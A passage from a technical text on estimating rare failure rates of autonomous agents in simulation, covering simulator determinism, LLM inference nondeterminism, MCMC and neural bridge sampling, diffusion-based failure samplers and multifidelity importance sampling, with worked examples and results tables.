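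The extra computation needed to replay a run depends on when the run branches. A 25-kilometre highway drive takes about 8,000 steps. If it branches 100 steps before the end, restarting from a saved state takes 100 steps, while replaying takes all 8,000, or 80 times as many. If the branching points are spread evenly over the run, replaying doubles the number of steps on average. It also roughly doubles the number in the gust example, where splitting with replays would still need about 1/200 as many steps as plain simulation.

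When saving is possible but slow, the tester can combine the two methods. With a saved state every 500 steps, the late branch in the highway drive takes 500 steps instead of 8,000.

A replay must reproduce the original run. If it drifts, the agent may reach the branching point in a different state, perhaps without having crossed the threshold. Discarding such replays would bias the estimate towards dangerous situations that are easy to reproduce. To detect drift, the tester can store some of the original run's states and compare them with the replay. CARLA, the driving simulator that Norden and colleagues used, has a recorder that can log vehicle speeds, traffic-light timings and other data for this purpose. A one-hour recording with 100 vehicles and 50 traffic lights takes up about 200 megabytes.

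### How repeatable a driving simulator is

Driving simulators often run on game engines, which are built for speed rather than repeatability. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, measured how much repeated runs differed in CARLA version 0.9.6. They gave cars and pedestrians fixed routes through a T-junction and ran each of six scenarios 1,000 times. They also ran other programs to load the computer's processors by up to 95 per cent. The table gives the largest standard deviation in any road user's position at any moment.

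| Scenario | All data | Load up to 75 per cent, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars that collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | practically zero | practically zero |

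A collision also affected cars that weren't involved. In one scenario, a second car began to deviate about 5 seconds after another car hit the pedestrian. The tester can avoid this problem by ending the run at the first collision if that counts as the failure, but not if the failure is, say, a pile-up of several cars.

Deviations can be so rare that a short check misses them. In the team's initial tests, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly, and the other three were off by more than about 10 centimetres. Even rare deviations are a serious problem when the failure rate is small. If a simulator deviates in three runs out of 1,000, and one in 3,000 of those deviations turns a near miss into a crash, the deviations add one failure per million runs.

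Processor load matters for splitting because testers like to run many copies at once. Chance and colleagues found that giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the deviations at high load but did not remove them.

CARLA has since added a deterministic mode for its simulated traffic, in version 0.9.11 (CARLA, *What better way to round off the year than with the release*, 2020). To use it, the tester has to set a seed and run both the world and the traffic in synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for a signal before each step. By default, it doesn't wait (CARLA, *Synchrony and time-step*). The deterministic mode makes the traffic's decisions repeatable, but it probably wouldn't have removed the deviations measured in the 2021 study, because the cars there already had fixed routes and ran in synchronous mode.

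MuJoCo's simulations are deterministic, but its developers guarantee exact reproduction only within a single version. Replaying a stored sequence of disturbances after an update may therefore produce a different run, and a failure found with the old version may not recur.

### Rounding errors in the agent

The agent can also vary between replays. A neural network adds up long lists of numbers, and a computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation in language-model services to the number of requests the server processes together, which changes with demand and changes the order of the additions.

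Rounding differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model chooses and therefore the text that follows. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, always choosing the most likely token. Across the 12 settings, the standard deviation of one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems was 9 percentage points with the common 16-bit format BF16 and zero with 32-bit numbers.

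Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared three types of graphics processor using three models and four sets of problems. The chosen tokens differed between processor types on 31 to 100 per cent of problems. On a single processor, changing which requests ran together altered 6 to 25 per cent of outputs in ten of the twelve combinations of model and problem set, and none in the other two. Fixing the order of additions in the layers that do most of the computation removed all the differences on a single processor. Between processor types, the tokens still differed on one problem in one combination.

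They also found that one model's standard prompt contained the current date, so tests that ran past midnight used a different prompt. This change alone could cause differences in up to 38 per cent of cases. A tester who replays such an agent has to store the date as well.

Software for running models has begun to offer repeatable output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one such option. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which discusses randomness in AI agents, distinguishes deterministic inference from seeding the sampler that picks each token. A replay that regenerates the agent's text needs both deterministic inference and a seeded sampler.

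Much of a language-model agent's memory is the text so far, which the tester can easily store, copy exactly and feed back to the model to continue with a new seed. The rest of the state is in the agent's tools. If the agent has deleted a file or sent a message, the copy needs a file system and a mailbox in the same condition, and an outside service may offer no way to restore them.

### Physical hardware

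A tester can't copy a real robot in the middle of a fall. Repeating the same commands and disturbances doesn't reproduce the run either because, according to MuJoCo's manual, small differences grow through contact in the real world as they do in a simulator. The tester can therefore only approximate splitting in time, by recording the robot's state whenever it crosses a danger threshold, putting it back into a similar state by hand or with a crane, and letting it continue. The copy will lack whatever the tester didn't measure, such as a warm motor or a loose screw, which may have made the original run dangerous.

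Importance sampling is easier to use on hardware because it only requires control over some disturbances and knowledge of their probabilities. Feng and colleagues applied it to the virtual traffic around a real car, and He and colleagues applied it to the starting positions of their robot arm. Randomness in the machine itself needs no weights as long as it behaves the same way under p and q, but the tester can't make the machine's rare faults more common.

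A tester can also use splitting to find failures in a simulator, then repeat the disturbances from each failure several times on the real machine. The share of repetitions that fail shows how accurate the simulator is in those situations. It does not estimate the real machine's overall failure rate, because the tester repeats only situations that led to failure in the simulator, and the machine may fail in others.

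## Sampling failure trajectories with Markov chain Monte Carlo

Subset simulation uses Markov chain Monte Carlo moves to vary its copied disturbance vectors, but a tester can also use these moves alone. The chain starts from one failing run and repeatedly changes it to draw samples from the failure-conditioned distribution q*, which gives a failing run with disturbance vector x the probability p(x)/μ. In the long run, different kinds of failure appear in the same proportions as in normal operation. If 70 per cent of an agent's crashes involve late braking, so will about 70 per cent of the samples. An engineer can use the samples to see which failure modes are most common and what typically leads up to each.

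Failing samples alone are not enough to estimate the failure probability μ, however many are drawn. In the gust example, raising the gust probability from 0.2 to 0.8 makes every failing path more likely by the same factor. The failing paths therefore occur in the same proportions relative to one another, even though the agent fails once in 349,525 runs at 0.2 and three times in four at 0.8.

μ is the normalising constant of the failure-conditioned distribution, the total that p(x) adds up to over all failing runs. Estimating it takes a link to a distribution whose total is known, such as p itself. Splitting builds that link stage by stage, and *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) points out that such estimates leave behind a set of failing samples as well. A chain that only ever visits failures has no such link.

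### One Metropolis step

The basic move goes as follows:

1. Take the current failing vector x and change it slightly at random to get x′.
2. Simulate the agent with x′. If it doesn't fail, reject x′.
3. If it fails, accept x′ with probability p(x′)/p(x), or always if that ratio is above 1.
4. After a rejection, count x again as the next sample.

The rule depends only on the ratio q*(x′)/q*(x), in which μ cancels. Suppose the agent fails when a standard Gaussian wind exceeds 4, and the chain is at 4.2. A proposed wind of 3.9 is safe, so the chain stays at 4.2. A proposed wind of 4.5 causes a failure but is less likely than 4.2, so the chain accepts it with probability e^(−(4.5² − 4.2²)/2), or about 0.27.

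If proposing a change from x to x′ is as likely as proposing the reverse, the chain moves between any two failing vectors equally often in each direction once its samples follow q*. This property, called detailed balance, ensures that later samples also follow q*. Early samples still depend on the starting point, so testers usually discard them, particularly if an adversary supplied an improbable failure to start from.

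Successive samples are also correlated. If the correlation is 0.95 between neighbouring samples and decays geometrically with the number of steps between them, 1,000 samples estimate an average about as precisely as 26 independent ones.

### Steps that work in high dimensions

The simplest change adds Gaussian noise to every disturbance:

x′ = x + r · ξ,

where ξ is a fresh standard Gaussian vector and r is the step size. With 1,000 disturbances this stalls. Adding noise nearly always moves the vector outwards from the thin shell where nominal vectors lie, to where p is much lower. Even before the simulator checks for failure, only 11 per cent of proposals pass the ratio test at r = 0.1, and 0.16 per cent at r = 0.2.

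At the best step size, about 0.07, a typical disturbance takes more than a thousand simulations to lose half its correlation with its starting value, and this number grows in proportion to the dimension. Hu, Yao and Li (2015), in *On an adaptive preconditioned Crank-Nicolson MCMC algorithm for infinite dimensional Bayesian inferences*, describe the same problem for unknown functions on a grid, where many standard algorithms become arbitrarily slow as the grid gets finer. Simulating a gust history at ever shorter time steps would cause the same slowdown.

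The preconditioned Crank–Nicolson proposal shrinks the old vector before adding noise:

x′ = √(1 − r²) · x + r · ξ.

If x follows the standard Gaussian distribution, so does x′, because the variances 1 − r² and r² add to 1. The proposal stays in the shell and already satisfies detailed balance for p, so the ratio test is unnecessary. *Variational Bayesian Approximation of Inverse Problems using Sparse Precision Matrices* (2021) gives the general rule, in which acceptance depends only on the likelihood of the data. Here the data is the fact that the run failed, so the tester accepts x′ whenever the agent fails under x′.

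The name comes from a numerical scheme that weights old and new values equally. *MCMC Methods for Functions* (2012) analyses a family of schemes with different weights and shows that only equal weights give a valid algorithm in infinite dimensions.

Suppose the agent fails when one combination of its disturbances, scaled to have standard deviation 1, exceeds 4. With r = 0.3, the chain accepts about half its proposals, whether there are ten disturbances or ten thousand, and a disturbance that has no effect on failure loses half its correlation with its starting value in about 30 simulations. Shrinking the vector moves it towards the safe region, so rarer failures require smaller steps. At r = 1 the proposal ignores the old vector, which is plain Monte Carlo.

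The same idea works for other disturbances. The tester can use any random change that preserves p, such as redrawing a few of the gusts from the nominal model, and again accept every failure.

### Regrowing part of a trajectory

Chemists use transition path sampling to generate new paths between two molecular states. The algorithm picks a point on an existing path, disturbs the momenta there, and simulates forwards and backwards to get a new path (*Path Sampling for Rare Events Boosted by Machine Learning*, 2026). *An Always-Accepting Algorithm for Transition Path Sampling* (2026) stresses that the method keeps the natural dynamics and needs no score for progress along the way, which splitting does need. The standard version rejects some of the new paths, and the paper proposes a variant that accepts them all.

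Because an agent's simulator can rarely run backwards, the tester can keep a failing run up to a random step, restart it there with fresh nominal disturbances, and see whether it fails again. A path's probability is the product of its transition probabilities (*Functional Adjoint Sampler*, 2025), so the shared beginning cancels in the acceptance ratio, leaving only a correction for length. If the tester picks the restart uniformly from the T steps of the old run, and the new failing run has T′ steps, the tester accepts it with probability T/T′, or 1 if the new run is shorter. Without this correction, the estimated average length of a failing path in the gust example would be 15.3 steps instead of 13.9.

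Forward-only regrowth changes the end of a run much more often than the beginning. From the straight path in the gust example, fewer than 4 per cent of restarts fail again, and three quarters of these failing restarts begin at position 9. The early part of the path, where an engineer might look for the cause, hardly changes.

*Correlation-Free Transition Path Sampling through Shooting Point Generation Guided by Committor Learning* (2026) addresses both the choice of restart point and the correlation between samples. It learns the committor, the counterpart in chemistry of the failure value function, and trains a generator to propose starting points near the transition, so that later paths no longer come from a Markov chain. It tests the method on a two-dimensional model and a polymer. According to *Stochastic Control Policies for Robust Molecular Transition Path Sampling* (2026), other methods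 construct entire paths with both ends fixed, some using Doob's h-transform. A trajectory that didn't come from the simulator might be one the agent would never follow.

All of these path samplers produce samples of the rare trajectories. By themselves they don't give the probability.

### Following the gradient

If the simulator is differentiable, one backward pass through a run gives the effect of every disturbance on the outcome. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm uses this information to propose

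x′ = x + τ · ∇ln π(x) + √(2τ) · ξ,

where π is the target distribution and τ sets the step size. An acceptance test then corrects for the drift. Skipping the test leaves a bias from the finite step size, as *A replica exchange preconditioned Crank-Nicolson Langevin dynamic MCMC method* (2022) notes for an unadjusted version. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo goes further in one move. It treats x as the position of a particle, gives it a random momentum, and follows its motion for several steps in a landscape where probable vectors lie low.

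Neither method works with a hard failure boundary. The target density is zero among safe runs, so there is no gradient to follow. Among failing runs, the only gradient is that of p, which points back towards normal operation.

In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) therefore smoothed the boundary by multiplying p by a narrow bell curve, with variance ε, evaluated at the run's distance to failure. Failing runs all have distance zero, so their relative probabilities don't change, and discarding the safe samples leaves the correct distribution over failures.

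A smaller ε wastes fewer samples on trajectories that don't fail, but it makes the slope of the smoothed target steeper and the chain's moves harder. For a Gaussian wind that causes failure when it exceeds 5, about half the samples from the smoothed target are failures at ε = 0.01, but only 8 per cent are at ε = 0.1.

The researchers tested a pendulum with a neural-network controller, a car approaching a pedestrian, and a lunar lander that had to estimate its own state. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 98, 78 and 16 per cent of the samples were failures, compared with 0.3, 0.05 and 0.003 per cent in plain simulation. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo percentages measure how often the sampler draws failures, not how often the systems fail. The method produces failing trajectories and their likelihoods under p, but it does not estimate the probability of failure.

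Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, sampled a different target, p(x) · e^(J(x)), where J is the cost of a run. This target favours severe outcomes but includes mild ones, because it has no failure threshold. It also depends on the scale of the cost. For example, if x is a wind speed with a standard Gaussian distribution and J = x, the target is a Gaussian centred at 1. Multiplying the cost by 4 moves the centre to 4. The shares of different failures in the sample therefore depend partly on the units of the cost.

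That is less of a problem for repairing designs, which was their purpose. Their algorithm alternates between sampling dangerous conditions for the current design and sampling designs that cope with them. On drone formations and power grids, two optimisation baselines appeared to repair all the failures they predicted, but 100,000 random tests showed a long tail of remaining ones. The failures sampled by their algorithm matched the worst cases in those tests better than the baselines' predictions did. Using gradients made a run take two to three times as long, but the Langevin version still usually converged faster than a random walk. The follow-up, *RADIUM* (2024), counts only cost above a threshold when it repairs a policy. Both methods produce only samples, not estimates of the failure rate.

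### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, combined gradient moves with a way to recover μ. Let m(x) be the margin by which a run misses failure, with m = 0 for a run that fails. Their method moves through a ladder of tilted distributions proportional to

p(x) · e^(−β·m(x)),

with β rising from zero. At β = 0 this is the nominal model, and as β grows it approaches the failure-conditioned distribution. The barrier is soft, so it has a slope at every safe run.

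The normalising constant Z(β) is the average of e^(−β·m) over nominal runs. It is exactly 1 at β = 0, which gives the calculation a known starting value. At any β, multiplying Z(β) by the share of runs sampled at that β that fail gives μ. The table shows this calculation for the agent that fails when the wind exceeds 4.

| β | Z(β) | Ratio to the row above | Share of runs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
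| 0 | 1 | – | 0.003 per cent |
| 0.5 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.02 per cent |
| 1 | 0.0302 | 0.197 | 0.1 per cent |
| 2 | 0.00245 | 0.081 | 1.3 per cent |
| 4 | 1.99 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.081 | 16 per cent |
| 8 | 6.33 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.318 | 50 per cent |

The five ratios and the final 50 per cent multiply to 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, the true failure rate.

With a real agent, the algorithm starts from N nominal runs and climbs one rung at a time:

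1. Choose the next β so that the estimated ratio is about a preset fraction.
2. Resample the N runs with replacement, in proportion to e^(−δ·m), where δ is the increase in β. This copies near misses and drops most of the safe runs.
3. Move each copy with several Hamiltonian steps that leave the new distribution unchanged, so that the copies spread out.
4. Estimate the ratio of the two constants.
5. Stop once a large enough share of runs fail, and multiply the ratios by that share.

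Step 4 uses the runs from both rungs. Between them lies a bridge, the geometric mean of the two tilted densities, and the estimate is

Z(β + δ)/Z(β) = (average of e^(−δ·m/2) on the old rung)/(average of e^(δ·m/2) on the new rung).

From β = 2 to β = 4 in the wind example, the two averages are 0.2025 and 2.49, so their quotient is 0.081, as in the table. The averages are less noisy because the draws at each β only have to reach the midpoint between the two. If the draws were independent, about 760 runs on each of the six rungs, or 4,500 in total, would bring the relative error of μ to 10 per cent, compared with 3.2 million plain runs. A real test needs more runs because the Hamiltonian steps also require simulations and the copies remain correlated.

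The noise depends on how much neighbouring rungs overlap. Two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and centres 4 apart overlap so little that estimating the ratio of their normalising constants with a 10 per cent error would take about 10,700 draws from each. The "neural" part of the method is a normalising flow on each rung, trained to reshape that rung's runs into a standard Gaussian. The reshaped rungs overlap more, and their normalising constants stay the same because the reshaping is invertible and corrected for stretched volume. The Hamiltonian moves also have a rounder distribution to explore. The flows add two simulations per run at each rung, which is little if each run already takes many Hamiltonian steps.

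### How it compared with splitting

Sinha and colleagues gave every method the same number of simulator calls, 50,000 to 100,000 depending on the problem, and repeated each test ten times. The table shows relative errors, converted from the mean-square errors in the paper.

| Test | Failure rate | Plain Monte Carlo | Adaptive splitting | Bridges without flows | Neural bridges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
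| Synthetic, two dimensions | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| Mountain car | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Racing, AttentionAgent | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Racing, WorldModel | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

In the mountain-car test, a small car has to rock its way out of a valley. A formal proof showed that its neural-network controller performed well from every starting position in a certain range, provided the car started at rest. A slight random starting velocity could make the controller fail. The failure region is thin and curved, and splitting did worse there than plain simulation.

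The rockets had to land within 15 metres of a target in wind described by 100 random parameters. For Rocket 1, plain simulation would need over 4 million runs to match the error of neural bridge sampling. Normalizing flows made little difference in this test, and multilevel splitting did nearly as well as neural bridge sampling.

The racing agents steered from images on random tracks, and failure meant a score of 150 or less. Their average scores were almost the same, 903 and 899, but one failed more than twice as often as the other. The simulator gave no gradients, so the researchers fitted a Gaussian process to supply them. These two rows need more caution than the rest because the reference rates came from 2 million plain runs with only about 50 and 19 failures. The paper therefore reports only the spread of the estimates, not their bias, and a method that always missed the same failures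 could still have a small spread.

The budget also counts a simulation and its gradient as a single call, which favours the gradient methods, and ten repetitions give only a rough measure of error. Even so, neural bridges had the lowest error in all six tests, and they are the only learned samplers in this section that estimate the failure probability.

The paper's error formula, which a tester can evaluate from a single pass, assumes that the chains have fully explored each rung.

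### Chains that stay in one failure mode

That assumption often fails when an agent has separate failure modes. For example, the crosswind agent fails beyond 4 on either side. If a chain is at 4.2 on the right, the Crank–Nicolson proposal has at most a 1 in 31,600 chance of landing in the failures on the left, whatever the step size, and an ordinary run has that same chance.

Tilted distributions let a chain cross the barrier only when β is low. At β = 2, a calm wind is as probable as a wind right at the limit, so the chain can cross. At β = 8, a calm wind is only about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ times as probable, and the chain gets stuck. Replica exchange runs chains at several values of β and occasionally swaps their states, so a stuck chain can cross at a low β and return. If the tester suspects that failures come in mirror images, a move that flips the sign of the wind is much simpler.

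In their 2023 study, Delecki and colleagues ran 10 to 30 separate chains from different starting points. This finds more failure modes but doesn't give the correct proportion of failures in each. For example, if the crosswind limits are 4 and −4.2, 70 per cent of failures come from the right, but five chains on each side that never cross would give an estimate of 50 per cent.

The pendulum results of Delecki and colleagues suggest such an error. Failures in one direction had an average log-likelihood of −28.1, and those in the other −17.4. The chains' overall average was −24.7, which implies that about two thirds of their samples fell in the less probable direction. Plain simulation found about 30 failures with an average of −18.4, which implies that only roughly a tenth fell in that direction. This comparison assumes that each direction's average is the same in both samples, but the chains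 could hardly have given the relative frequencies of the two directions without further correction.

Several checks can reveal poor mixing. The tester can count how often chains cross between modes, and compare the variation between chains with the variation within them. The tester can also start a new chain at a failure found another way, such as by an adversary's search, and check whether the old chains ever come near that failure. In bridge sampling, the tester can estimate each ratio from the lower rung alone and from the upper rung alone. The two estimates disagree if a mode has disappeared between the rungs and its loss changes the ratio. None of these checks can detect a mode that no run has reached.

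Structural-reliability researchers still treat this as an open problem. Kanjilal and Bect warn in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) that trapped chains make subset simulation's failure probabilities inaccurate. Their method estimates a failure probability using intermediate regions chosen so that samples survive in several directions from the start.

### Diffusion models trained on failures

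Recent work on autonomous systems has moved from Markov chains to generative models, which can jump between modes because each sample is a new draw. A diffusion model turns random noise into a sample by removing the noise in many small steps. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model to generate disturbance vectors for a requested level of safety. They began with nominal vectors, used the model to generate more dangerous ones, simulated these, and retrained it on the most dangerous vectors so far.

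They tested systems with up to 1,200 disturbances, using at most 100,000 simulations each. To see how well the samples matched real failures, they collected 1,000 failures per system by plain simulation. For a lunar lander that failed 5.6 times in ten million runs, that took 2 billion runs and 520 days of processor time. The diffusion model made the lander fail in 67 per cent of runs and covered 88 per cent of the real failures, meaning that each of those had a generated failure close by. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning caused failures in 91 per cent of runs but covered only 3 per cent of the real ones, and a two-peak cross-entropy proposal found none.

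Coverage shows whether a kind of failure is present, but neither coverage nor the training guarantees that it appears with the right frequency. The nominal model supplies the first batch, but later rounds retrain the learned model on its own output without importance weights or an acceptance test. Unweighted refitting made the cross-entropy method drift in the gust example, and this procedure could drift in the same way.

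*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to an intersection where the initial traffic varied. Another car approached from one of four directions while sensor noise misled the agent.

| Other car comes from | Plain failure rate | Failing share of generated runs | Coverage of real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
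| South | 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ | 21 per cent | 80 per cent |
| West | 2.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9 per cent | 43 per cent |
| East | 9.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 per cent | 78 per cent |
| North | 7.57 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 per cent | 90 per cent |

The first row of plain simulations alone took 707 million runs. The safest direction has by far the highest generated share, so the shares don't rank the four directions correctly by danger. For cars from the west, the model missed more than half of the real failures, although the paper describes coverage as high in all four scenarios.

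Some uses of diffusion samplers don't depend on exact frequencies. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) compresses one into a faster model that supplies possible failures to a car's planner. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) steers a diffusion model towards high-risk scores to find failures. It proves that this makes failures more frequent if and only if they score higher on average than safe runs, and it treats the steering as a form of importance sampling. In principle, a tester who could compute a diffusion model's densities could use the model as a proposal and weight its samples to estimate μ. Delecki and colleagues mention the potential to compute likelihoods in their 2024 paper, but neither they nor Wang and colleagues report such an estimate.

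Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, later applied the method to a commercial self-driving truck's planner, simulating another vehicle cutting in ahead of the truck. The truck never crashed in 2,000 plain runs. After 1,000 training runs, the diffusion sampler produced nine collisions in 300 runs, and in four of them the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. A reinforcement-learning adversary caused collisions in 95 per cent of its runs, but the sensor errors it used were much less likely and followed a single pattern.

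Despite its title, the study does not use importance weights to estimate a failure rate. Its only upper bound on the planner's failure probability, about 0.15 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, comes from the plain runs. That bound assumes a pessimistic model of sensor noise, which the researchers chose as an upper limit instead of measuring the truck's real sensors.

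## Using cheaper simulators and data from earlier agent versions

The most accurate simulator a tester has is usually the slowest, because it renders camera images and runs the agent's complete software. A faster simulator might take longer time steps, or give the agent the true positions of other cars. Its failure rate can't replace the accurate simulator's, because some of its failures wouldn't happen in the accurate simulator, and it misses some that would. But it can still reduce the number of runs a test needs in the accurate simulator. Failing disturbances, proposals and value functions from tests of earlier agent versions can help too.

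### Letting the cheap simulator shape the proposal

In multifidelity importance sampling, which Peherstorfer, Cui and colleagues introduced in *Multifidelity importance sampling* (2016), a cheap model decides where the accurate one runs. Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger (2018), in *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization*, describe the procedure:

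1. Draw many disturbance vectors from p and run them all in the cheap simulator.
2. Fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the vectors that fail there.
3. Draw fresh vectors from the mixture, run them in the accurate simulator, and weight each failure by p/q.

The estimate uses only the runs of the accurate simulator in step 3, so it is unbiased for that simulator's failure rate no matter how wrong the cheap simulator is, as long as the mixture covers everything that can happen under p.

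For example, suppose an agent fails when a standard Gaussian wind exceeds 4 in the accurate simulator and 3.7 in the cheaper one. The cheaper simulator's failure rate is then 3.4 times too high. But a Gaussian proposal with standard deviation 1, centred on the average wind in the cheaper simulator's failures (3.94), needs only about 460 accurate runs to estimate the correct rate with a relative error of 10 per cent. A proposal centred at 4.2, fitted to the accurate simulator's failures, needs about 450.

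Collecting 100 failures in the fast simulator takes about 930,000 runs. If each takes a thousandth of the time of a run in the accurate simulator, the whole test takes as long as 1,400 accurate runs, compared with 3.2 million for plain Monte Carlo. Correcting the fast simulator's limit would save about ten accurate runs, so it's hardly worth the effort. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) studies the trade-off between improving the fast model and running the accurate one more often.

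A tester can combine several fast simulators. *Combining multiple surrogate models to accelerate failure probability* builds one proposal from several inaccurate models. Kramer, Marques and colleagues (2019), in *Multifidelity probability estimation via fusion of estimators*, instead make a separate estimate from each proposal and average the estimates, giving more weight to those that vary less. On a simulated jet flow, this reduced processor time by 65 per cent. If an agent has several failure modes, this weighting can give the most weight to a proposal that misses one of them, because that proposal's estimates may hardly vary.

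A more basic problem is that the cheap simulator can't produce some failures at all. In Norden and colleagues' tests of OpenPilot, one crash happened because the sun blinded the camera. A simulator without images would never produce that crash, so a proposal fitted to its failures would leave the crash as rare as before, or make it rarer. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026) repeats the warning against excluding regions that are possible under the nominal model. A Gaussian mixture excludes no region, but as with other fitted proposals, keeping the nominal widths or mixing in some nominal runs is safer.

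The two simulators also need compatible disturbances. If the accurate one has additional disturbances, such as lidar noise, the tester can draw those from the nominal model, and their probabilities cancel in the weights. A change of time step is harder to handle. The tester could repeat each half-second gust for five steps of a tenth of a second, but then all five gusts would always be identical. If gusts are independent under the nominal model, this almost never happens, so the proposal has to vary each step separately.

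The survey also describes a scheme that accepts the fast simulator's result unless it is close to the failure boundary, in which case it runs the accurate simulator. The tester can make the error as small as desired by widening the range around the boundary where the accurate simulator runs, but must know how wrong the fast simulator can be. For an agent, that error rarely has a limit, because a slightly different sensor reading can make a car brake in one simulator and swerve in the other.

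### Carrying a single failure across

In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) used a low-fidelity simulator, which takes less compute, to speed up the search for failures in a high-fidelity one. Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary by reinforcement learning to find the most likely failure. Koren et al. first ran it in the low-fidelity simulator, then used the failure it found as a demonstration in the high-fidelity one. Training there started ten steps before the end of the demonstration, and the starting point moved back four steps each time the adversary caused a failure. If five starting points in a row produced no failure, they rejected the demonstration as an artefact of the low-fidelity simulator.

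The agent was a simple driving rule approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. The table shows how many steps of accurate simulation the search took to find a collision.

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Accurate simulator alone | Starting from a cheap failure | Also reusing the cheap adversary | Cheap steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
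| State rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| No filtering of noisy positions | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
| No simulated lidar | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 100,000 |

The time saved depends on how much faster the less accurate simulator is. In the third row, starting from a failure found in the fast simulator saves time only if each of its steps takes less than about a quarter as long as a step in the accurate one. The paper also gives a single result per case, with no measure of variation between repetitions. Reusing the adversary trained in the fast simulator helped in all three cases where it was possible, but elsewhere in the project the reused adversary sometimes found no failure when one trained from scratch did. Koren and colleagues suspect that the reused adversary had already settled on a narrow range of disturbances and no longer explored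 enough.

They also say that the method doesn't estimate a total failure probability. It steers the search towards failures that exist in the simulator that takes less compute, and they warn that this bias could make an estimate significantly too low.

### Subtracting correlated noise

The cheap simulator can also reduce noise when the tester runs it on the same disturbances as the accurate one. If a batch happens to contain more cheap failures than expected, it probably contains too many accurate failures as well, and the tester can correct for this. Write A for the share of runs that fail in the accurate simulator, B for the share of the same runs that fail in the cheap one, and μ_B for the cheap simulator's true rate. The corrected estimate is

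A − β · (B − μ_B).

The result that takes less compute to produce is called a control variate. The correction has mean zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any β fixed in advance. The best β multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes on a single run.

This works well for average scores but much less well for rare failures. Suppose the accurate simulator fails with probability 10⁻⁵, the cheap one with probability 2 × 10⁻⁵, and both together with probability 0.8 × 10⁻⁵. The cheap simulator catches 80 per cent of the true failures, which sounds good. The correlation is

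ρ ≈ 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ / √(10⁻⁵ × 2 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.57,

so ρ² is 0.32, and the variance falls by only about a third. For a relative error of 10 per cent, the tester needs 6.8 million accurate runs instead of 10 million, even if the cheap rate is known exactly.

For rare failures, ρ² is approximately the share of failures in the accurate simulator that also occur in the faster one, multiplied by the share of failures in the faster simulator that also occur in the accurate one. Here the shares are 0.8 and 0.4, so ρ² is about 0.32. To reduce the variance tenfold, both shares would have to be about 95 per cent.

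The same fast simulator is more useful for choosing which disturbances to run in the accurate one. If the tester separately samples disturbances that cause failures in the fast simulator and those that don't, about 2 million accurate runs are enough. The tester needs nearly all of them to look for the 20 per cent of failures that the fast simulator misses. A smooth proposal distribution could reduce this number much further if the missed failures lie close to the ones the fast simulator catches.

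Replacing the cheaper simulator's result with a predicted failure probability doesn't change the conclusion. Even if the predicted probabilities are exactly right, ρ² is roughly their average over the runs that fail. In the earlier example of hard and easy starts, a control variate would reduce the variance by only about 1 per cent. The best proposal reduced it much more, because choosing that proposal only requires knowing which starts are riskier, not which runs will fail.

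Normally the tester has to estimate the cheap rate too. Peherstorfer and colleagues give the variance for the same total computing time, relative to using only the accurate model, as

(√(1 − ρ²) + √(c · ρ²))²,

where c is the time for a cheap run divided by the time for an accurate one. With ρ² = 0.32 and c = 0.01, this is 0.78. At c = 0.1 it is slightly above 1, so the tester would do better without the cheap simulator.

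### Simulation combined with a few real trials

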